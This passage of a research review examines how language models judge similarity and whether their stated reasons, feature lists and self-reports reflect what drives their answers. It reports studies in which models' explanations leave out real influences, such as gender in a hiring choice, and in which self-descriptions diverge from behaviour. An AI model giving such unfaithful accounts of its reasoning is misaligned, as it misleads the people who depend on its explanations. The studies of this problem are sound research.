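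In another task, participants named the colour that best fits a word, and each answered twice. A person's two colours tended to be closer to each other than to other people's colours, as we would expect if people have lasting differences of opinion. If all the simulated participants were the same rater, each one's two colours would be about as far from each other as from the other participants' colours.

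The models' answers were never as diverse as people's, whether Murthy and colleagues raised the temperature or gave the models identities. They also tried adding unrelated Wikipedia sentences, either intact or with their words shuffled, to test whether any unusual text would increase diversity. Models further trained on human or AI preferences were generally less diverse than comparable models without this training. The assumption that sampled answers can represent a population therefore failed here, though larger models might do better with richer descriptions.

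Using several different models as raters may not make the ratings independent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared 18 models' answers to 279 questions and found that they were often alike in meaning even when worded differently. If the errors of 18 raters correlate at 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as the average of two independent raters.

### Ratings in different formats

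Psychologists know that people use numerical scales differently, but they often assume that a scale's format affects only the units of the ratings. If so, someone who rates a sparrow as more similar to a penguin than to a bat on a 7-point scale should do the same on a 20-point scale.

People's ratings of difference are often nearly the reverse of their ratings of similarity. When Tversky and Gati collected both for 21 pairs of countries, the two correlated at −0.98. But when they had people choose between pairs, 67 percent of one group said that West and East Germany were more similar than Ceylon and Nepal, and 70 percent of another group said that the two Germanys were more different. Tversky and Gati explained this by proposing that shared features count for more when people judge similarity than when they judge difference. Their participants knew a lot about the two Germanys, so they could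 think of many shared features and many distinctive ones.

A change of format can also affect whether a model does the task at all. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, people were asked which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. When the researchers gave models the same short question, most had an accuracy of around 0. So the researchers wrote two longer versions, adding instructions to answer with exactly one of the two words, not to repeat the third word, and not to use a full sentence. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, did well only with all of these instructions, while the other models ranked much the same on both longer versions. Comparing models with people therefore sometimes requires asking them different questions.

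In a recent experiment on preferences rather than similarity, even the strength of the models' apparent preferences differed between response formats. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of 12 tasks, which ranged from writing a poem to planning the sabotage of nuclear plants, and their choices were used to calculate a rating for each task. In one format, the models could reply freely, and in the other, they had to return one of the two options. The ratings from the two formats agreed on whether each task was better or worse than doing nothing, but often differed considerably on how much better or worse.

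Part of the difference arose because both models often refused to choose between harmful tasks when they could reply freely, which shouldn't happen when they compare sparrows and penguins. But the free format also let the models write some reasoning before choosing, and that could easily affect similarity ratings too.

A rating is also a piece of text, and some numbers are more common in text than others. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97 percent when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent when it was 29, presumably because 30 is the more common number. If this happens even in counting, where there is a correct answer, a model might well favour 70 over 69 when rating similarity from 0 to 100. People like round numbers too, so this may be a difference of degree. A preference for round numbers would also affect a 100-point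 scale more than a 7-point one, so ratings on the two scales could differ for reasons unrelated to the animals.

### Features that came to mind

When people list features, psychologists usually treat the list as a sample of what came to mind, and use the number of people who mention a feature as a rough measure of its importance. Tversky gave people 70 seconds for each vehicle, so they probably wrote down the features that occurred to them most easily. The question also influences what people think of. In Aguilar and Medin's experiment, shared features made up 32 percent of the lists when people rated similarity and 19 percent when they rated difference.

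When asked to list features, a language model produces text that is likely to follow such a request. Even a feature that appears in every list, such as a penguin's inability to fly, may appear only because it is commonly written about penguins.

Ku and colleagues give some indirect support for this concern. When GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher, it was right 51 percent of the time if the answer was a likely sentence but only 13 percent of the time if it was an unlikely sequence of words, even though likelihood shouldn't matter in decoding. This result doesn't show whether likely phrases also displace features that matter to the ratings.

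Training can also discourage a model from stating an association that shows up in its other answers. When Ku and colleagues had GPT-4 assign words to the names Julia and Ben, it often assigned home, parent and wedding to Julia, and office, management and salary to Ben. When asked directly whether women are poor managers, it gave a cautious answer and advised against stereotyping. A model could similarly leave a gender association out of its description of a nurse or an engineer but still rate the two jobs as less similar because of it. This is more likely for people and social groups than for animals such as penguins.

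Some influences on a model's ratings would seem odd in a description. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) had models rate the similarity of whole numbers from 0 to 999, then compared the ratings with the numbers' difference in size and their Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. The numbers 199 and 200 are close in size but three changes apart, while 199 and 899 are far apart in size but differ by one change. Both distances helped predict the ratings, and Levenshtein distance still had an effect when the numbers were written in base 4 or base 8.

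A model describing 199 might list "odd" and "prime" but is less likely to list "ends in two nines". The ratings could then depend partly on a feature that never appears in the lists. A model might likewise rate a horse and a seahorse as more similar because of their names. That is only a guess, because we learn very little about an animal from the spelling of its name, whereas a written number consists entirely of digits.

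A model might also have memorised feature norms, which are lists of features that people gave in earlier studies and psychologists published. Any that are on the internet could be in its training data. If a model repeated them, its features would predict people's similarity ratings very well, but we would learn little from them about the model's own ratings. GPT-3's results had this pattern, but general knowledge of animals and tools could also have produced it. GPT-3 also said that anvils have wings, which is unlikely to have come from published norms.

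An experimenter could test for memorisation by giving the model the beginning of a published list and checking whether it continues with the same features in the same order. A match would be more convincing if the list had unusual wording or mistakes, since a model could produce common features, such as that penguins swim, without having memorised the list. The experimenter could also compare items that appear in published norms with similar items that don't. If the model's lists resemble people's much more closely for the published items, memorisation becomes more likely. A model that memorised a list could still use the features in it to judge similarity, so the experimenter would still have to test the features against the ratings.

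### The case for using the same methods

Ku and colleagues argue that researchers can use similarity judgements "just as easily" with language models as with people. They reason that psychologists developed these methods for minds whose workings they couldn't observe directly, and that researchers have the same difficulty with closed models. An experimenter who has only a model's answers can still use its similarity judgements to work out how it organises a set of items.

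The maps of pitch and colour from Marjieh and colleagues are good evidence that the ratings carry information about the items. It is hard to see how a preference for round numbers or for the first item in a pair could make notes an octave apart seem especially similar, or arrange colours in a wheel. Researchers can also draw the maps without assuming anything about prominence, populations or what came to mind.

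Ku and colleagues warn that a model may do badly because of how a question is phrased, even if it has the relevant ability, and they suggest using what we know about training to predict where its answers will go wrong. They don't claim that models answer in the same way as people, so their position is compatible with most of the problems above. But explaining the ratings with listed features is harder than drawing a map from them. Researchers knew about the colour wheel and the octave before they tested any models, so they could recognise a good result. They have no such standard for how much feathers should count when a model compares a penguin with a sparrow.

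## Experiments on whether stated reasons drive a model's answers

A feature can predict a model's similarity ratings without having any effect on them. To test whether a model's stated reasons determine its answers, researchers need independent evidence of what those answers depend on. They can train the model to follow particular reasons and then ask it what its reasons are. They can also change the part of a question that the model says it relied on and see whether the answer changes.

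Researchers have tested whether stated reasons drive a model's answers using choices between products, medical predictions, yes-or-no questions and judgements about grammar. None of these experiments involved judging how alike two things are, so applying their results to similarity ratings requires an inference. That inference is fairly safe for choices between options with listed attributes, because the model has to weigh several features against one another, but less safe for the other tasks.

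### Planted weights

Suppose a model says that price matters most when it chooses a washing machine for someone. Even if its choices depend mostly on price, it may have said so only because most people care about price. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

They used 100 characters, each choosing one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, was buying a condo, and Thor a refrigerator. The options always differed on the same five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 on each attribute. The character chose whichever option had the higher total

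Σ ωᵢoᵢ

Here oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled so that attributes are comparable, and ωᵢ is the character's weight on that attribute. If Macbeth's weight on ceiling height was −70, he preferred low ceilings. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini further (fine-tuned them) on 50 choices by each character. These examples did not include the weights.

The researchers therefore knew the correct weights before asking the model to report them, and the model couldn't guess them from common sense, since a character was as likely to want a small condo as a large one. Because a model might not learn the weights perfectly, the researchers also had it make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the weights behind them with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options. They judged the model's reports against these estimates.

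The researchers collected the reports by telling the model to decide as Macbeth would but to state only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They always collected choices and reports in separate contexts, and they averaged ten reports for each character.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
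| Learned weights and the fine-tuned model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights nobody planted and reports, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Before fine-tuning, the models could barely predict the weights, so common sense alone does not explain the fine-tuned models' reports. Still, the reports' correlation of 0.54 with the weights means that they accounted for only about 29 percent of the variation.

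To improve the reports, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested whether the improvement carried over to 100 new characters with no planted weights. For these, the models had to judge questions such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like from what they had already learned.

The new characters are the closest case to similarity ratings, because nobody planted the weights for them, just as nobody plants the weights a model uses to compare a sparrow with a penguin. The improvement is encouraging, and the models couldn't have picked up sensible preferences from the training examples, which used random weights. But common sense could again explain it. A model's idea of what Jean Valjean is like could shape both its choices and its report, and another model with the same idea might have described the weights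 equally well. Similarity ratings raise the same difficulty, because anyone could guess that feathers count when a model compares birds.

According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest observed correlation between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80, so the trained models came close to the best human result. The researchers did not test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on the choices might also have given the models a tendency to describe them correctly. Singh and colleagues consider the experiment's controls against guessing strong, but also note that the reports may come from stored knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision.

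Reports from stored knowledge could still describe similarity ratings accurately. But more training might change the ratings without updating the description, much as the stated weights lagged behind the choices in the study by Atkinson and colleagues.

### Weights fitted to ordinary choices

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared the reasons models stated with reasons fitted to their choices, without planting any reasons in the models. They had four models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each drug was rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. After choosing, the model named the attribute that mattered most.

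The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 new ones. For each new problem, they multiplied each attribute's fitted weight by the difference between the options on that attribute. They treated the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as the fitted reason. The regression predicted 80.4 percent of the language models' choices, but the fitted reason matched the one the language model named only 61 percent of the time.

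Although there are four attributes to choose from, the right baseline for the 61 percent is well above 25 percent, because a model will rarely name an attribute that counts against its choice, and often only one or two count in its favour. Suppose all the allowed combinations of levels were equally common, and a model named one of the favourable attributes at random. It would match the fitted reason at least 59 percent of the time when the formula had predicted its choice correctly, and almost never when the formula had been wrong. The overall score for random naming would therefore be at least about 48 percent, and the highest possible score about 80 percent, which makes 61 percent a modest result.

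The models rarely gave absurd reasons. When the researchers replaced the drugs' durability with the symmetry of their packaging, the models named symmetry at most about 0.3 percent of the time. Match scores ranged from 37 percent for GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning to 85 percent for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with it. Asking in a fresh context how decisive each attribute was didn't improve the average match, which was still 61 percent.

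If this carries over to similarity judgements, a model would be good at leaving out features that don't matter but much worse at saying which of the rest matters most. That would be a problem for stated weights, because almost every feature in a sensible description of a penguin is relevant to some comparison.

### Predicting answers from explanations

Researchers can also test a model's explanation by measuring whether people or other models predict the model's answers better with the explanation than without it. If they do, the explanation improves the model's simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict its answers.

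Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using data on such things as heart disease, employees who might quit and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. A model answered the first question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score, normalised simulatability gain, is

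(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the most that accuracy could have improved. The predictors were right 74.00 percent of the time without Claude Opus 4.5's explanations and 81.38 percent of the time with them. The gain is therefore (0.8138 − 0.7400) / (1 − 0.7400) = 0.284, so the explanations removed about 28 percent of the predictors' errors.

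Every model had a positive gain, from 11.0 percent for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 3 4B is also a small model, so larger models don't always explain themselves better.

Part of the gain may have little to do with the reasons in the explanations. Without an explanation, the predictors tended to expect the model to change its answer too often. When a model had given the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a different one 17 to 39 percent of the time. With an explanation, this fell to between 12 and 20 percent. An explanation could have this effect just by making the original answer seem well supported.

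Mayne and colleagues addressed this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the model's own explanation. For the GPT-5 models, it was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with the others. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning that a model knows something about itself that an outside observer cannot work out from its answers. But another model's explanations provided 88 to 95 percent of the gain, so most of the predictive value did not require self-knowledge.

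The gain also depended heavily on the subject. It averaged 42.8 percent for diabetes and 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictions worse (−30.4 percent). It is not obvious where similarity ratings would fall in this range.

The share of explanations that misled all five predictors ranged from 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B. The researchers repeated the questions for two models to estimate a noise ceiling, the largest gain a perfect predictor could achieve. The ceiling was 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The gains were about 35 percent for both, so the models' inconsistent answers explain only part of the shortfall.

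All the predictors in this study were language models, and people seem to benefit much less from a model's explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that were variations of ones it had already answered. Their accuracy was 61.4 percent without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4 percent with them. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

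After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic. People did better when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question.

Language models did much better than people in the same study. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. The explanations may have revealed less than these gains suggest. Without them, the weaker model scored 40.5 percent on one type of question, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. It could answer that it couldn't infer the answer, so it probably declined to guess on many questions and guessed more often once it had an explanation. The researchers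 do not claim that the explanations were faithful, even where they helped.

The human result is a reason not to judge feature lists by whether they seem to explain a similarity rating. A person who reads that bats and sparrows both fly may feel more confident about how the model would rate a bat and a bee, without predicting the rating any better.

### Influences that explanations leave out

An explanation can mislead by what it omits, even if everything in it is relevant. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, character and skills, but never gender. (People can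 miss causes in the same way, as the shoppers did with the position of the stockings.)

To measure such omissions, the researchers had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They then measured how much the model's answers changed:

effect = Σ p′ ln(p′/p)

The sum runs over the possible answers, where p is the probability of an answer to the original question and p′ is its probability after the change. The effect is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. Swapping the genders has an effect of 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The researchers also counted how often the explanations cited each concept as an influence. A model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them.

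They tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 medical licensing exam questions about patients. The ranges in brackets are 90 percent credible intervals.

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

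The intervals are too wide to rank the models, all of which are now old. The individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. They all mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

A model can also score high while rarely mentioning a factor that influenced its answers. One social question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, mainly because its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had a large effect on its answers. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.28, but only about 2 percent of the explanations mentioned their wealth.

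A model comparing a sparrow with a bat could mention flight but not size, even if size had more effect on the similarity rating. Changing the animals' sizes might reveal the omission.

### Whether models know themselves better than others do

If a model has privileged self-knowledge, it should describe itself better than another model can with the same information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this standard to sampling temperature. A model writes a sentence and judges whether its temperature was high or low. Other models then make the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence.

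The choice of the other model matters because models from different companies may disagree about many things. A model may then predict its own answers best simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles the other model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) dealt with this by including nearly identical models, such as versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

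They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". One measure of a model's knowledge was the difference in log probability between the sentences:

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

One measure used the model's probabilities to show which sentence it was more likely to write, and by how much. The other came from asking the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable. If a model can introspect, its answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow those of a near-identical model.

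The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher than the similarity between models would predict. A second experiment, on which word should come next in a text, had the same result. The models were generally good at recognising the grammatical sentence, whether judged by their answers or their probabilities, so they had not simply misunderstood the question. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might do better.

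This result also weakens the evidence for self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues report. They compared each model only with models from other families, so the advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points might disappear against a near-identical model. But the two studies tested different abilities, and a model that can't report the probability of a sentence may still correctly report which symptoms it relies on when it diagnoses heart disease.

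Binder and colleagues had earlier trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that a model predicted itself better than a second model trained on the same behaviour did. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts that study with the one on grammar and calls the evidence mixed. Some researchers also train models to describe their activations, the numbers they compute internally as they run, but these descriptions are a different kind of report from a list of reasons.

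Models' general descriptions of themselves are no more reliable. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 25 models rate themselves on statements about how they behave, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. Across five traits, including caution and wordiness, the average correlation between the models' ratings and people's was 0.09. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

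A question about general character is harder to answer than a question about one decision, so this is only weak evidence about feature weights. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about asking a model how much flight matters "in general" when it compares animals. A question about a particular set of animals would be closer to the decisions that Plunkett and colleagues studied.

### Two experiments that could test similarity ratings

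The methods above could be adapted to similarity. The two designs that follow are proposals, and neither has published results behind it.

The first experiment would train a model on similarity ratings of invented animals, calculated from feature weights the experimenter chose. Suppose a dorf is horned, striped and nocturnal, and a mipple is horned, striped and aquatic. An imaginary rater gives horns a weight of 5, stripes 1, being nocturnal 3 and being aquatic 2. With θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5, the contrast model gives a similarity of 6 − 1.5 − 1 = 3.5. The experimenter would convert such numbers to a scale from 1 to 7 and fine-tune the model on many of the resulting ratings, without ever showing it the weights. In a separate context, the experimenter would then ask the model how much each feature counts.

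The experiment would need many raters, perhaps 100, as in the study that had Macbeth choosing between condos, because one rater with a handful of weights would give too few numbers for a meaningful correlation. The features would have to occur independently of one another, or the experimenter couldn't tell which of them the model had learned to use. Giving some features, such as horns, a weight of zero would also help, because a model that guesses will probably say they matter. The original model's guesses would show how well common sense alone predicts the weights.

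Descriptions of condos list their attributes, but someone who asks how similar a sparrow is to a bat normally gives only the names. The experiment should therefore have a second version, in which the model first learns what dorfs and mipples are like and then rates them by name. If the ratings still followed the planted weights but the reports became less accurate, the condo results would generalize poorly to ordinary similarity ratings.

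A model that accurately reports planted weights may still be unable to report the weights it uses for real animals. To test this, the experimenter could train the model to report planted weights and check whether its reports about sparrows and penguins also improve, as the reports about Jean Valjean did.

The second design needs no fine-tuning. The experimenter asks a model how much each feature counts, then has it rate the similarity of a sparrow and a bat and, separately, of a sparrow and "a bat that cannot fly". If w is the weight of flight, the contrast model predicts that the second rating will be lower by (θ + α)w, because flight is no longer shared and becomes a feature that only the sparrow has. The same change to the bat should make it more similar to a penguin, by βw, because flight was a feature that only the bat had.

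| Pair | Similarity with an ordinary bat | Similarity with a flightless bat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow and bat | 2.5 | −2 | −4.5 |
| Penguin and bat | −2.5 | −1 | +1.5 |

These numbers use the feature lists from the earlier worked example, with a weight of 3 on flight and 1 on every other feature. The opposite directions make this a good test, because if "that cannot fly" merely made the bat seem odd, it would probably lower both ratings. The experimenter would repeat this with other features, such as fur and size, and check whether the features with the largest stated weights caused the largest changes.

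Mentioning flight at all may increase its influence on a model's rating, so the experimenter should also collect ratings for "a bat that can fly" as a control. Describing a bat as flightless may also imply that it is injured or lives on the ground, in which case the change in the rating would reflect more than flight. Matton and colleagues note that their method can fail when concepts are correlated in this way. Using real animals would avoid some of the strangeness of a flightless bat. The kakapo, for example, is a parrot that cannot fly, although it is also much heavier than most parrots.

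If the ratings hardly changed, the model might be responding mostly to the word "bat". The experimenter could check by replacing the name with a description, such as "a small furry animal with wings", and comparing the ratings with and without a mention of flight. If flight affected the ratings only when the name was missing, the model would be able to use the feature but would not normally rely on it to compare bats with birds.

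## Features recovered from a model's choices and activations

Researchers can look for a model's features by collecting a large number of its similarity judgements and working out which features would produce them. With an open model, they can also search its internal activations for features. They can then compare the features found by either method with those the model names.

### Fitting dimensions to choices

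A derived dimension is a feature that a computer infers from a model's choices. The usual method is the one Hebart and colleagues used for people. The experimenter collects odd-one-out judgements on many triplets of objects. The computer then gives each object a random number for each of about 100 dimensions, which have no meaning yet. Each number represents how strongly the object has that feature, and it can't be negative.

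To get the similarity of two objects, the computer multiplies their numbers dimension by dimension and adds up the products. If s(i,j) is the similarity of objects i and j, the probability that k is the odd one out is

P(k is the odd one out) = exp s(i,j) / [exp s(i,j) + exp s(i,k) + exp s(j,k)]

Suppose there are only two dimensions, and the sparrow has the numbers (1.5, 1), the penguin (1.5, 0) and the bat (0, 1). The similarity of sparrow and penguin is 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 × 0 = 2.25. The similarity of sparrow and bat is 1, and that of penguin and bat is 0. The bat is the odd one out with a probability of 0.72, the penguin with 0.21 and the sparrow with 0.08.

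The computer adjusts all the numbers, a little at a time, to minimise

−Σ log P(observed choice) + λΣx

The first sum is large when the table gives a low probability to the choices the model made. The second adds up all the numbers in the table, so it penalises every number above zero. As a result, most objects end up with high numbers on only a few dimensions, and the computer drops any dimension on which every object is close to zero. People then name each remaining dimension by looking at the objects with the highest numbers on it. In the example, they might call the first dimension "bird" and the second "flies".

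The penalty and the ban on negative numbers make the dimensions worth naming. Without them, the computer could rotate the whole table and mix "bird" and "flies" into two new dimensions. The similarities, and therefore the predictions, would stay the same, but the individual dimensions would have no particular meaning.

Like Zeigenfuse and Lee's rule, this is a version of the contrast model in which only shared features count, but here objects can have a feature to varying degrees.

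### The dimensions of GPT-3.5 and Gemini

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Each model judged about 4.7 million triplets drawn from 1,854 everyday objects, or 0.44 percent of the possible triplets. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and descriptions, while Gemini received photographs, as people had in the original study. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number in the human data.

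| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Share of the ceiling reached | 87.1% | 85.9% | 95.4% |
| The same, after subtracting chance from both | 74% | 74% | 91% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

Random guessing would get one in three choices right, so the fourth row is a better guide than the third. By that measure, the dimensions leave about a quarter of the predictable variation in the models' choices unexplained.

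Some of that quarter may reflect the objects' positions in the question. McKnight and Fyshe (2024), in *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments*, found that GPT-3.5 strongly preferred objects in certain positions, a preference that a table of object features can't represent. They dealt with it by asking about each triplet in all six orders and taking the most common answer.

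McKnight and Fyshe used 1.46 million triplets of the same 1,854 objects and found 39 dimensions for GPT-3.5, while Du and colleagues found 66. The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on the data and on the researchers' rule for which ones to keep, so we shouldn't treat it as the number of features GPT-3.5 has.

Over half of GPT-3.5's 39 dimensions correlated above 0.5 with a human dimension that had a similar label, such as "food-related". But the object similarities derived from GPT-3.5's dimensions correlated with the human ones at only about 0.42. Both can be true because two raters can use many of the same features but weight them very differently.

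The studies also agree that GPT-3.5 lacks the dimensions for red, white and black that people have. It has narrower categories instead, such as frozen treats, hot drinks, and livestock as distinct from wild animals. The difference may come from the materials, because people saw photographs while GPT-3.5 read descriptions that might not mention colour. But Gemini did see the photographs, and Du and colleagues found a "colourful" dimension for it and none for a specific colour.

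McKnight and Fyshe warn that even if GPT-3.5's dimensions are similar to people's, it may not use them as people do, or use them in other tasks. The second warning matters most here because Suresh and colleagues found that GPT-3's ratings hardly matched its triplet choices. Dimensions that predict a model's odd-one-out choices may therefore not predict its ratings.

### Who names the dimensions

In both studies, people named the dimensions. Ten researchers on Du and colleagues' team looked at the top 12 images for each dimension and described them in one or two words, and then the lead researchers chose a label. McKnight and Fyshe had six people look at objects from several points along each dimension. Some found it hard to see a continuous meaning and judged mostly by the objects at the two ends.

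A label is therefore someone else's guess about what the model's choices have in common. If sparrows, ducks and penguins have the highest numbers on a dimension, one person may label it "bird" and another "has feathers". If the model then lists "has feathers" for a penguin, this counts as a match only if the second person did the labelling.

Du and colleagues also had a later version of Gemini label each dimension from nine images. They judged its labels inconsistent with their own for 9 of the first 58 GPT-3.5 dimensions and 21 of the first 58 Gemini dimensions. For example, they called one dimension "serried/stacked", and the later Gemini called it "round objects". They attribute such differences to the model's difficulty with abstraction, but there are no known correct labels to show which is better. The later Gemini's labels aren't self-reports either, because it was asked only what the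 pictures had in common.

Correlating a derived dimension with verified features would be safer than naming the dimension. The dimension gives each object a number, which an experimenter can compare with a column of a verified feature matrix, such as the one recording whether each object has feathers. However, features that always occur together in the set will match the dimension equally well.

Du and colleagues' data would also allow a comparison with the models' stated reasons, though they don't report one. Their prompts told both models to answer first and then explain, so each choice should come with an explanation. To find the dimension that mattered most for a particular choice, they removed each dimension from the table in turn and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In one triplet, people's choice depended on "red" and GPT-3.5's on "protective". An experimenter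 could check whether GPT-3.5's explanation mentioned protection, much as Freedman and Toni compared stated and fitted reasons for choosing a drug.

Even a perfect match would be evidence only that the features predict GPT-3.5's similarity judgements, not that GPT-3.5 uses them to make those judgements. Removing "protective" from the table changes the table's predictions but doesn't change GPT-3.5.

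### Similarity read from activations

Researchers can measure the similarity of two words from a model's activations without asking the model a question. They give it each word separately, record the activations as vectors with thousands of dimensions, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

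If a model's answers depended only on the cosine similarity between its activations, its choices should agree with those similarities. Du and colleagues compared the two for two open models on 48 objects and found a correlation of 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also processes images. But they took Llama's activations only from its last layer and Qwen's only from the part that processes images. Models compute their answers over many layers, so a different layer might have matched the choices better.

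*Cat, Rat, Meow* compares every layer of 32 open models with human similarity judgements. The researchers used 2,539 triplets, each with at least 17 human judgements, and counted how often the word with the higher cosine was also the one most people chose. They then asked the instruction-trained models the same questions in words. The table shows how often the best layer and the stated answers agreed with people. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

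| Model | Activations, best layer | Stated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Individual people agreed with the majority 82 percent of the time, so even the smallest models' activations matched the majority nearly as often as a typical person did. Those models' answers were no better than guessing. Within these families, only the largest model's answers matched the majority as often as its activations did. Phi-3.5-mini's answers also did, though it is a fairly small model. Choosing the best layer by its agreement with people inflates the activations' score, but with over 2,500 triplets, probably by only a point or two.

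The study compared the models' activations and answers with people's choices but not with each other, so the larger models' equal scores don't show that their answers came from their activations in that layer. Llama-3.1-8B's activations and answers each differed from most people's choice on 18 percent of triplets. If the two sets of triplets didn't overlap, the activations and answers would differ from each other on 36 percent.

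The tentative suggestion that models choose "rat" as more similar to "cat" where people choose "meow" came mainly from the activations. It rests on ten triplets in which every model without instruction training disagreed with most people. Some of those triplets don't fit the suggestion, such as the choice between "prosthetics" and "buck" for "screw".

Instruction training also changed the activations, raising the best layer's agreement with people from about 0.66 to 0.79 in the Qwen models. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that instruction training was the strongest predictor of a human-like similarity structure in the choices of 77 open models. Features found in a model before this training may therefore not be the ones that matter in the version people talk to.

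Studdiford and colleagues used choices rather than activations because there is no general way to tell which layers carry a model's knowledge of meaning. This problem is worse when comparing many models with different designs. They collected 35,000 choices per model on 128 objects.

### A dimension nobody would list

Activations can also reveal a shared dimension that neither people nor models are likely to name. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) studied concreteness, or how closely a word relates to things we can see or touch. "Table" is concrete and "justice" is abstract, but someone listing a table's features probably wouldn't write "is concrete".

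Forty German speakers judged all 9,880 triplets of 40 nouns and then rated how concrete each noun was. Nobody had mentioned concreteness during the triplet task, but differences in concreteness still correlated at 0.53 with the similarities derived from their choices, after the researchers controlled for word length, word frequency and spelling.

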